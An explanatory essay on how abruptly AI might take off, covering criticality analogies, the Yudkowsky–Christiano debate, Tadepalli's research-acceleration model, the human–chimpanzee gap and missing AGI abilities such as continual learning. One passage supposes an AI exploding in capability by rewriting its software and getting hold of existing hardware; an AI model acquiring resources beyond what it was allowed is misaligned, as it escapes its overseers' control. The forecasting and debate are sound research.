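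Yudkowsky's writings contain both ideas. The entry quotes him on simple gears that make up 2 percent of a machine's mass, though removing them reduces its performance by far more than 2 percent. His example is children who grow up without human contact and so lack the knowledge and habits that other people pass on. Elsewhere he says that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture mostly a matter of deep insights, which sounds much more like a secret sauce. The difference affects who might cause a jump. A small team could stumble on a gear, but a rival seven days behind might be about to find it too, whereas a deep insight would probably take longer to rediscover.

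Yudkowsky also notes that evolution cannot have produced a literal missing gear, one that the rest of the machine was built around, because every ancestor had to work without it. Engineers, however, can spend years on a machine that does nothing until it is complete.

### Criticality

AI that improves AI could have a different kind of threshold, which depends on feedback more than on the number of parts. Physicists understand such thresholds well from nuclear chain reactions. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. One neutron leads to k neutrons, then to k², then to k³, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

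1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

When k is 0.9, the chain produces 10 neutrons in all, and when k is 0.999, it produces 1,000. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and if k is above 1, each generation is larger than the last.

The same formula describes a reactor that receives a steady supply of neutrons from outside. In *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, from a US Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook, a reactor with a k of 0.6 receives 100 neutrons in every generation. The number present rises from 100 to 160, then 196 and 218, and levels off at 250. *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), from the same handbook, shows that raising k from 0.6 to 0.986 would increase the multiplier from 2.5 to 71.4. A reactor below the threshold can thus multiply its supply many times over, but its output depends on that supply and settles at a finite level.

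*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the question of self-improving AI with the first man-made critical nuclear reaction. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. After each step, the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would not settle this time. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

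At that point k was 1.0006. The neutron level rose slowly because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been slightly below 1. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006 by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi would not have had time to react, even though the pile would have been over the threshold by the same margin.

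Yudkowsky asks whether something similar holds for the returns on improving intelligence, and describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement makes the next so much harder that progress soon stops. In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up the world economy gradually, because no single AI contributes more than a small part of the total progress. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its software or getting hold of existing hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He says he is not arguing by analogy, and the cases do differ in an important way. Unlike the neutrons in a pile, which do not add uranium to it, an AI's discoveries could change how productive its later research is.

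### Why self-improvement does not imply a jump

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano argued that mediocre self-improvers will come before great ones. Yudkowsky replied with criticality, a simple model of feedback in which a chain reaction with a k of 0.999 has a hugely different output from one with a k of 1.001. He agreed that a mediocre self-improver would exist first, but said it might come only five days before a great one, rather than five years. Similarly, the first critical pile was almost critical an hour earlier.

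Yudkowsky is right about where the two reactions end up, but they take many generations to separate. After 1,000 generations, a chain that starts from one neutron has produced about 630 neutrons in total if k is 0.999 and about 1,700 if k is 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the totals are about 1,000 and 22 million. The gap therefore opens suddenly only if the generations are short. A thousand rounds of self-improvement would take 17 hours if each lasted a minute, and 83 years if each lasted a month.

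Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* focuses on the length of a generation, the time it takes to complete one round of AI improving AI. Some rounds take seconds, such as an AI redesigning the software tools around itself. Improving the methods for the main stage of training takes months, and developing a new technology for making chips can take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. He thinks a plausible path starts with exponential growth at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the loops, settles into much faster exponential growth once they cannot get any shorter, and eventually levels off. Even a mild version of this path could be dangerous, since research at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

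In AI, the work of human researchers corresponds to the outside supply of neutrons. Suppose people make improvements at a steady rate, and each improvement allows AI to find k more of the same size. Once the effects build up, total progress is the people's own progress multiplied by 1/(1 − k). If k rises from 0.5 by 0.1 a year, the multiplier goes from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10, before k reaches 1 in the fifth year. In this case, the mediocre self-improvers that Christiano expects would accelerate research over several years. But if one discovery raised k from 0.5 to 1.1, research would go from twice the speed of people working alone to growth without limit, skipping the multipliers in between.

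Whether self-improvement produces a jump therefore depends on how k changes. This is close to Martin's argument. He accepted that an AI with human-level ability in every relevant respect would improve itself very quickly, and that AI in 2020 could hardly do so at all. Because of the feedback loop, progress must speed up somewhere between those two points, but it need not do so all at once, so Martin asked for an independent reason to expect a threshold. In the continuous version, AI speeds up research a little, then somewhat more, and progress is already fast when AI reaches the human level. AGI would also arrive sooner in that version, other things being equal, because AI would have been helping for longer.

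A missing gear could be that reason. For example, an AI might write code and run experiments very well but be unable to tell which results are worth following up, so people have to choose every new direction. If it gained that judgment in one step, k might jump. The argument would then depend on the usual conditions for a jump, applied to the parts of AI research, and self-improvement would make the consequences much larger.

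*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* shows this separation in its summary of well-known participants' views. It lists both Yudkowsky and Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky as expecting a discontinuity that does not depend on self-improvement. It lists the economist Robin Hanson as expecting neither, although he thinks the economy could come to double in weeks or months.

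### Tadepalli's model of AI research

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, has tried to estimate whether better software alone could keep accelerating AI research if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, but a temporary speedup would not be enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

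The model divides AI research into many tasks that complement one another. AI can improve in two respects. Its capability is the share of research tasks that it can do at all, and its efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Being much better at a task that AI could already do therefore counts as efficiency here, contrary to ordinary usage. The level of AI technology, A, grows according to

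dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β),

where R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 or less and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β is positive and makes new ideas harder to find as technology advances.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans must still do limit research output. With L human researchers, and AI able to do a share α of the tasks, output can never exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), however much work the AI does. With σ at 0.61 and half the tasks automated, this limit is about six times what the humans could produce alone. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to do the work of 500 more. Without efficiency gains, that computing power can't do the work of any additional researchers, so output can never exceed that of 1,500 researchers,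 even if AI can do every task.

Efficiency and capability therefore both have to improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must be greater than 1. For efficiency, the return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. For capability, it is the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles for the same increase in research. As in the minimum rule, acceleration sustains itself only if the smaller of the two returns is above 1, so a high return on one cannot make up for a low return on the other.

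The efficiency estimate compares how fast the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen with how fast research staff have grown. Each year, the cost has fallen by a factor of roughly two and a half and staff have grown by about the same factor, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses AI's time horizon, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that AI can complete half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Combined with data on how long the tasks in METR's test take people, this trend implies that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend that came from using more computing power, Tadepalli puts the capability return at 3.45.

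These figures are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew values for the six main inputs from plausible ranges 200,000 times. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56 percent of the draws and the capability return in 85 percent. Both were above 1, which makes acceleration self-sustaining, in 49 percent. Looking at only one return would therefore overstate the chance of self-sustaining acceleration. Efficiency was the smaller return in 80 percent of the draws, and the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. Self-sustaining acceleration never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

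The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The evidence is thin. Estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and the data on staff and on efficiency cover different periods. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could be one of the largest bottlenecks, so the figure may be too high. It may instead be too low, because the model does not capture an explosion driven by AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions.

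In this model, capability and efficiency both rise smoothly with the level of technology, so 49 percent is not the chance of a jump either. Even in the draws where technology heads toward infinity at a finite date, it passes through every level. The acceleration may also be slow. With a return of 1.07, doubling cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5 percent. With a return of 2.2, near the top of Tadepalli's range, it would more than double the growth rate. Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that feedback loops are extremely sensitive to small differences near such borderlines, while measurements of AI progress are rough. An estimate of 1.07 is so close to 1 that it hardly favors either outcome.

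The model's formula for research output can still show how a jump might happen. Suppose there is enough computing power for AI to do the work of 10,000 researchers for every human on staff, but AI can do only 90 percent of the tasks. With σ at 0.61, research output is about 315 times what the humans could produce alone. If one advance let AI do virtually all the remaining tasks, output would rise to about 10,000 times the human-only level, a gain of more than thirtyfold. If AI instead learned those tasks a few at a time, output would reach about 1,400 times the human-only level at 95 percent of tasks and about 7,800 times at 99 percent.

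## Does the gap between humans and chimpanzees show that a jump is coming?

Human evolution is the best-known real case of modest changes to a mind having enormous effects. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, and only the human lineage has developed advanced technology such as nuclear reactors. Christiano thought this comparison was the best argument for a fast takeoff, though still a weak one. Yudkowsky thinks it reveals something about intelligence that Christiano's reply does not explain away.

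### The argument

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. According to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra module for engineering. Human brains are three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex.
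2. Humans have achieved vastly more. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology but not 10 percent of the environmental impact.
3. A few million years is a short time in evolution. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it cannot have added very many.
4. A small addition to the parts of an ape's brain was therefore enough to produce general ability.
5. AI developers might find a similarly small addition to the parts they already have.

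Some people think humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees simply because they had more brain. AI Impacts describes this version of the argument, which predicts that AI will improve disproportionately as developers use more hardware. But AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware is so effective, developers will already be using huge amounts of it by the time they approach AGI. According to the supplement, OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, about four years later, is 1.8 trillion. If human brains are 3.5 times the size of chimpanzee brains, that growth is equivalent to repeating the increase between five and six times. Parameters are only a loose equivalent of brain size, and a threshold could still lie further on, but tripling a system's size evidently does not produce a leap like ours every time.

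Yudkowsky puts more weight on design. In his account, chimpanzees have all the parts of a general intelligence except reflection. If so, reflection would be a missing gear.

The change may not have been sudden when it happened. The supplement accepts that our ancestors' brains grew bigger and better in small steps. Chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors, and the species in between have died out. If *Homo erectus* were still alive, the gap would look less like a single step, though perhaps only slightly, since *Homo erectus* made similar stone handaxes for over a million years. So the case is better evidence for a threshold than for a part that arrives all at once.

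### Selection for usefulness

Christiano replies that natural selection was not favoring science or technology for most of this history. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, named this the "changing selection pressures" argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). The traits that make a chimpanzee successful overlap only partly with those that make it good at inventing or teaching. So it would not be surprising if simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at both, since selection had never favored those changes. Selection does not favor a skill because it will help a creature's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot.

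AI developers, by contrast, will select for usefulness all along. Christiano argues that progress tends to be continuous in whatever a process selects for, and can be very abrupt in everything else. AI Impacts makes the same argument and adds that selecting for human-like success could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat less capable. The "chimpanzee" stage of AI might therefore be a mediocre research assistant, which developers would build and put on sale well before they had a good one.

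Christiano also sets a limit on how much the human case should change anyone's mind. Let p be the probability that shifting selection pressures would have produced the gap even if intelligence improves smoothly when people select for it. Seeing the gap can multiply the odds that intelligence inherently improves in jumps by at most 1/p. Someone who starts at 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) and thinks p is one half should end no higher than 33 percent. If p is one tenth, the limit is 71 percent.

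Yudkowsky objects that theories that explain away awkward observations often deserve a low prior probability, which would make p small. But Christiano's theory also has independent support, because traits often change quickly when the selection on them changes, as in dog breeding. So p is probably not tiny.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky agrees that selection did not aim at general ability. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says that people evolved to chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit one another, and that the same brains could also design a nuclear plant. But he argues that, whatever selection favored, the existence of humans shows that the space of possible designs contains a place where a small change to a chimpanzee-like mind lets it master many new domains at once. He adds that evolution did not pass through creatures that generalized 95 percent as well as humans and had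 a tenth of the impact, because "that's not how the underlying cognitive technology worked".

He seems right that such a place exists, but AI developers may not reach general ability from the same direction. Ape minds had been adapting to ape life for millions of years when the crucial changes came. Yudkowsky concedes that the path should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality, and that GPT-3 was already more general, in a shallow way, than an animal at a similar stage. He finds it very plausible that AI will first become general while it is weaker than a human. That is close to Christiano's view, but Yudkowsky thinks this stage would be short, because developers could then give the system a hundred times as much computing power.

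*Foom & Doom 1* makes the related argument that the human brain is an existence proof of a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers have yet to discover. The brain proves that a general intelligence can exist, but not that a crude version of the same design would be useless.

### Could chimpanzees have had culture?

Ngo argues that Christiano's reply depends on two claims. One is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The other is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Ngo was about 50 percent confident in the claim about animals and 30 percent in the claim about people.

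He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, but seriously lack cultural ones, such as language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations, with very rough credences:

| Why other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until other skills are near the human level | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly |
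| Selection does not directly favor culture | 45% | Christiano's reply may hold |
| Culture is too complex to acquire without those other skills | 15% | Some skills could come quickly once others are in place |

Culture might become useful abruptly because a small improvement in copying can greatly increase the number of people a skill is passed to. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability f, the expected length of the chain of people who have it is 1/(1 − f), the same formula as for a chain reaction below its threshold. Raising f from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the length from 10 people to 20, and at 0.99 it reaches 100. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to imitate than others, as catching a fish is easier than building a house, so skills might become stable one after another as copying improved, and their total number could rise smoothly. Ngo agreed that the argument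 was not conclusive, but thought accurate copying would matter more where some skills are prerequisites for others.

Selection might also fail to favor culture because culture requires more than one individual. A speaker needs a listener, and the listener needs a reason to trust the speaker. Ngo pointed out that many altruistic behaviors have overcome similar obstacles, for example by starting among relatives. He still gave this explanation the most weight, because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

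Natural selection may have missed something simple for millions of years, and AI researchers might do the same. Ngo recalls that the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help a chimpanzee. Researchers design modern AI only at a high level and leave the details to a training process that they understand poorly and that may select for the wrong abilities. If ideas and computing power are complements, an idea that researchers find late will produce a larger jump, because they will have more computing power to use with it.

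### Objections to Ngo's critique

In the comments on Ngo's post, one reader asked why he had become only slightly more confident in a fast takeoff. The reader reasoned that if Christiano's reply needs both claims, and they are independent, it has a 15 percent chance of succeeding (0.5 × 0.3). Ngo should then have been 85 percent confident that the reply did not defeat Yudkowsky's argument. Ngo answered that he was rebutting a rebuttal of one piece of support for the original claim. With each further level of rebuttal, he said, people become less sure that they are arguing about the right thing and leave out more of the other considerations.

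Another objection was that Ngo's first question supported the opposite conclusion. Simple changes that give apes culture must exist, since humans evolved, and if equally simple improvements to neural networks remain to be found, that is a reason to expect a jump. Ngo clarified that he meant changes that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. He was asking whether useful intermediate stages had been available all along. He also imagined breeding monkeys for their progress toward a technological civilization. He thought Christiano would expect those monkeys to progress much more continuously than our ancestors did. Ngo himself leaned slightly toward expecting a path similar to our ancestors'.

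A commenter named Rohin denied that evolution had overlooked anything. He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it unusually fast because of the mathematics that physics required. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a sharp jump, but only because the student had been trying to learn physics instead. On this view, what researchers select for matters more than how skilled they are. Even if they were as shortsighted as natural selection, AI would improve continuously as long as they kept choosing the more useful system.

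Rohin's objection weakens Ngo's comparison between researchers and evolution, but it holds only if even a small amount of the crucial ability is useful. If small amounts are useless, neither evolution nor researchers can favor the ability by selecting for usefulness. The disagreement therefore depends on whether culture, or whatever its equivalent in AI might be, is useful early on.

### Culture or individual brains?

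The argument also assumes that the difference in achievement comes mainly from differences between individual brains. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, attributes it largely to language and to technology that each generation improves, and notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. Psychologists have also found that apes are close to human infants in working memory and in understanding simple physical systems, but far behind in learning by imitation. The comparison is imperfect because infants' brains have years of growth ahead, but it suggests that humans first gain a large lead over apes in social learning.

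The timing also points to culture. Chimpanzees seem to maintain traditions such as termite fishing and nut-cracking through social learning, and O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) think early hominins probably began with a similar kind of culture. They date humanity's extremely rapid innovation to only the last 12,000 years or so, and credit it partly to people giving one another reasons for doing things. Brain size explains this timing poorly, because human brains had by then been roughly their present size for well over 100,000 years, and Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large, had already died out.

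The difference in brains also matters, because something about the human brain lets it absorb a culture that an ape's brain cannot. People have raised chimpanzees in their homes, surrounded by language, and none learned to hold a conversation.

In *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, Henrich and Tennie draw on theory in which genes and culture evolve together. Henrich has suggested that most species face a start-up problem. The benefits of a very large brain outweigh its drawbacks only if there is plenty of know-how to learn, but only animals with large enough brains can build up that know-how. Our ancestors may have overcome this problem after they left the trees, when they lived in larger groups and could more easily find and copy one another's tools. Henrich calls this account speculative. If it is right, brains and culture were complements, and humans are an example of a large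 gain from combining the two, even though no single change to the brain produced it.

### Would AI get the same boost?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes culture as releasing an overhang. Animals learn throughout their lives, but before culture, everything they learned was lost when they died. If a brain makes two small updates a second over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. Even if people passed on only a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

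Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to recover, because developers put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of choosing among millions of short-lived ones. Developers train each new model from scratch, but if each uses ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much as the newest, so reusing that work would gain little. This part of the argument depends on computing power growing rapidly from one model to the next. If ten models in a row used the same amount, the first nine together would have used nine times as much as the tenth.

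Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either through AI doing AI research or through AI seeking out its own training data. Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that these closely resemble how humans took off, by working out how to train other people and creating lessons for their children. The resemblance is real, but Pope expects a smaller relative jump because neither process would suddenly be orders of magnitude faster than everything before it, the way culture was much faster than genetic evolution.

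How fast human progress looks also depends on the timescale. Yudkowsky says that 10,000 years of improving our mental tools is very short in evolutionary time, and likens it to AI going from mediocre to great at self-improvement in about a month. But 10,000 years is also 500 human generations, most of which would have noticed little change. Christiano instead proposes that a new process overtakes an old one at about the time the two are equally fast. By that reasoning, when AI research done by AI first overtakes human research, it would be moving at roughly the human pace.

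In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Ngo says he found the analogy fairly compelling until he looked into the details. He came to think that a sharp cultural shift had helped cause the gap, and that AI training will have no such shift. Yudkowsky replied that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that people imagine a smooth future for AI only because they do not yet know what will happen. Ngo answered that people will do whatever AI cannot, while early humans had no such help. He thinks early humans would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had been there to teach them.

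The human case shows that small changes to a mind can have large effects. It is much weaker evidence of how often they do, because it is a single example, and only a species that had made the leap could discuss it. It is weaker still as evidence about AI, which people select for usefulness and train on human culture from the start. For this reason, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that language and science may not be thresholds for AI. It also doesn't claim to know what the threshold was for humans, which might have been communication, a grasp of abstract concepts, or a mixture of abilities that each had to be good enough before the whole could work.

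## Which pieces of AGI are said to be missing, and would the last one matter most?

Nobody knows which abilities took humans over their threshold, if there was one, but several researchers have listed abilities that AI still needs. Martin started from four that Stuart Russell gave in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: language and common sense, cumulative learning, discovering hierarchies of action, and managing one's own mental activity. Russell offered these as examples of conceptual breakthroughs still to come, so an AI with all four might lack something else. Enough time has passed since 2019 to compare the list with later progress in AI.

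### Russell's four pieces in 2026

To understand language as people do, an AI must know the everyday facts that writers leave out, such as what happens to a glass bottle when someone drops it on concrete. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes that question in tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, already got full marks for common sense. It scored 6 out of 10 for reading and writing, and GPT-5 scored 10 in 2025. AI systems now largely have this ability, and it was useful even when they had only part of it.

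Cumulative learning means building new knowledge on what one already knows, as each generation of scientists does. AI now contributes to that process. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists among AI's achievements by late 2026 proving a result about the equations of fluid flow, writing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, and finding faster ways to multiply matrices. These results build on centuries of human mathematics, and later systems can build on them. But AI has lacked a way for a single model to keep what it learns on one job and use it on the next, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

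People plan a trip abroad in large actions, such as booking a flight, and work out the smaller ones, down to each muscle movement, as they go. Russell thought AI needed to discover such large actions for itself. Genewein and colleagues cite AI's conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Working on its own, AI also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs. It could hardly have done such work without dividing it into stages. But programmers had already written about those stages at length, so these feats are weaker evidence that AI can invent kinds of action nobody has described.

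Managing one's mental activity means deciding what to think about next and when to abandon a line of thought. AI improved at this from 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before they answer. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), describes such models breaking a problem down, reacting to their own reasoning and abandoning unproductive approaches. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that AI was still worse than people at judging whether it had done something well, at least in a way that would hold up once the AI trained on its own judgments.

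All four abilities have therefore appeared at least in part, and each seems to have had some value before it was complete. This partly supports Christiano's view of how pieces arrive. How much a system gains from getting the last one is a separate question.

### An AI that lacks one piece

As a thought experiment, Martin imagined an AI that is good at all but one of these things. Christiano expects much more of such an AI than MIRI does. Martin's own intuition was that it would be far ahead of the AI of 2020 but still behind very advanced AI, though he did not know how seriously to take that intuition.

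Rob Bensinger of MIRI traced the disagreement to different pictures of what AGI will be like. In what he called an unfair caricature, he compared it to two people arguing about the power of an atomic bomb before either understood nuclear physics, one thinking of the bomb as a better kind of TNT and the other as a small sun. For AI, he asked whether researchers would learn how to build systems that can act in a messy physical world through many small advances, or through a few events that took them from not knowing how at all to knowing. In the second case, they could suddenly make much better use of the computing power they had.

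Yudkowsky imagines such an event, in which a developer adds reflection to perception, concepts and memory. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he points out that engineers who had assembled these parts could, unlike evolution, make the brain 100 times larger by buying 100 times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. The result would have more brainpower than went into designing it, so it could design something smarter still.

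In this scenario, most of the jump comes after reflection, the last piece, is added, because reflection lets the system use hardware that was already available. Someone could therefore agree that reflection is missing and still expect a modest jump, if they thought the first working version would need all of its developer's chips.

Yudkowsky then imagines an objector who says that, five years before a self-improving AI, somebody will have built a different AI that is general enough to have a big economic impact but can't improve itself. He asks what kind of AI that would be, and why nobody built the self-improving version in those five years. Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots, are now a partial answer to his first question, because they write software and prove theorems without matching people at everything. But they have not doubled the world economy,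 so they are not yet the intermediate stage that Christiano's test requires.

### The universality argument

Christiano expects developers to make AI universal, or able to go on learning anything, early, even if that makes it slow or expensive. He thinks people imagine a threshold because they picture a weak AI as a person with a handicap, which shrinks until the AI suddenly becomes universal and takes off. In 2018, he thought that researchers could already build an AI that would keep learning on its own without limit, but that they hadn't done so because it would be really slow and universality wasn't important to performance.

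Yudkowsky accepts that the first general AI may be weaker than a human, but doubts that it would be weak in every respect. When our ancestors began to think deeply, they could not write code, do exact arithmetic or inspect their own design. An AI that had just become general might be able to do all three, and might reach superhuman skill at Go after one day of playing against itself. He also objects that Christiano needs to establish much more than he argues for. A slow takeoff requires that an AI general enough to double the world economy arrive about four years before any AI that would become overwhelming if given more computing power.

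Neither account neatly fits what has happened since. Developers have built AI with immense knowledge and skill, but its ability to keep learning has lagged. Christiano's remark about performance may explain why, since other improvements were easier to make. But even if each decision to postpone an ability is sensible because the system works well enough without it, the rest of the system will be far advanced by the time the ability is added, which makes a late jump more likely.

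### How many breakthroughs remain?

The last breakthrough is a bigger step if few remain, so *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* needs an estimate of how many are left. Martin and Eth took the number so far as their guide and set out three ranges:

| Remaining breakthroughs | New paradigms | Decent-sized breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 0–2 | 0–9 |
| Intermediate | 3–9 | 10–100 |
| Very many | More than 10 | More than 100 |

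In their model, whole brain emulation would probably need more breakthroughs than an AGI built from present methods. More would also likely be needed if improvements in intelligence are hard to find near the human level, or if few environments naturally select for general intelligence. Evidence that AGI will arrive soon suggests that few breakthroughs are needed, since there would not be time for many.

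The answer depends heavily on what counts as one breakthrough. Russell's list has four items, which puts it in the top row and makes the last item a quarter of the work. If each item stands for ten smaller breakthroughs, the list belongs in the middle row and the last breakthrough is a fortieth of the work. The top row contains the paths most likely to end in a jump, but it also includes perhaps the smoothest path of all, in which no breakthroughs remain and more computing power, with minor improvements, is enough.

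Genewein and colleagues offer some evidence that AI progresses in small steps. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in recognizing images has fallen by a factor of about three every year since 2012, and they attribute such gains largely to many small changes adding up. But this evidence is about the computing power needed for things AI could already do, and a new ability might not arrive in small steps.

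In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander replies to people who think that LLMs cannot become AGI and conclude that AGI must be far off. He considers how long the next major advance would take, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably take about as long again as it already has. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and LLMs to 2017. On one common version of the rule, if T years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of waiting more than t years for the next is T/(T + t). Nine years after the first LLMs, that gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, it gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25 percent chance within about five.

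Alexander expects a new paradigm to take over wherever LLMs stop improving and to continue at the same rate. He argues that laboratories will not risk a new method while the old one still works, and will try known alternatives if it stops working. He also observes that LLMs took five years to become a commercial success mainly because developers had to scale them up, whereas a new method could have huge amounts of computing power almost at once. This second point weakens the first, because a method that goes straight from small experiments to the largest data centers skips the slow growth in hardware that helped to smooth the rise of LLMs. If the new method also uses computing power more efficiently than LLMs, there is little reason to expect it to improve at the same rate.

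### An uneven set of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace arguments about what counts as AGI with a score. They define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They use a standard theory of human intelligence to divide general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
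| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Three of the abilities on which GPT-4 scored zero had improved substantially two years later. Scores from only two models can't show whether any of these abilities improved suddenly, because many other models came between them. The scores do show that AI's weakest abilities aren't necessarily the last to improve.

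Adding up the points applies the averaging rule, which assumes that no ability depends on any other. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that this lets excellence in one area hide a complete absence in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent. He says many models of that time relied on workarounds to "fake persistence", such as taking in huge amounts of text at once or looking things up in an outside store.

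How much the last piece matters depends heavily on the rule for combining scores. Suppose a developer changed GPT-5 only by giving it a perfect long-term memory. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, its score would rise from 57 to 67. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, it would rise from 0 to about 61. Most of that second rise would come from the first crude version of memory. A memory that earned only 1 point out of 10 would lift the geometric mean to about 49, and the other nine points would add only about 12 more. If general capability did depend on memory this strictly, the time to watch for a jump would be when memory first worked at all.

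GPT-5 was plainly useful, so either a rule that gives it zero is wrong or its workarounds deserve some credit. Either way, recent AI is close to a real case of Martin's thought experiment, with lasting memory as the weak ability. Systems of this kind have proved theorems and rewritten large programs, which fits Christiano's expectation better than MIRI's. But because their memory is poor, they provide little evidence of how much more an AI could do with a good one.

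### Would continual learning cause a jump?

Continual learning, which means gaining knowledge and skill while working, has become the most popular candidate for the missing piece. Patel argued in June 2025 that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, which LLMs don't do. He compared instructing an LLM to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt and learn about earlier mistakes only from written notes. He thought that without progress on this problem, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar jobs.

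Patel expected a solution to bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models". Copies of one model could work in every job in the economy and pool what they learned, so the model might become a superintelligence without further advances in its algorithms. But he expected people to see a "broken early version" first, rather than a sudden solution, because laboratories have an incentive to release innovations quickly. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

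In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel still expected AGI within a decade or two, but he now thought continual learning would improve gradually. He compared it to the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 demonstrated strikingly in 2020 and developers had been improving ever since. He predicted that laboratories would release something they called continual learning in 2026, that rivals would soon copy the first success, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He therefore did not expect the first laboratory to pull far ahead.

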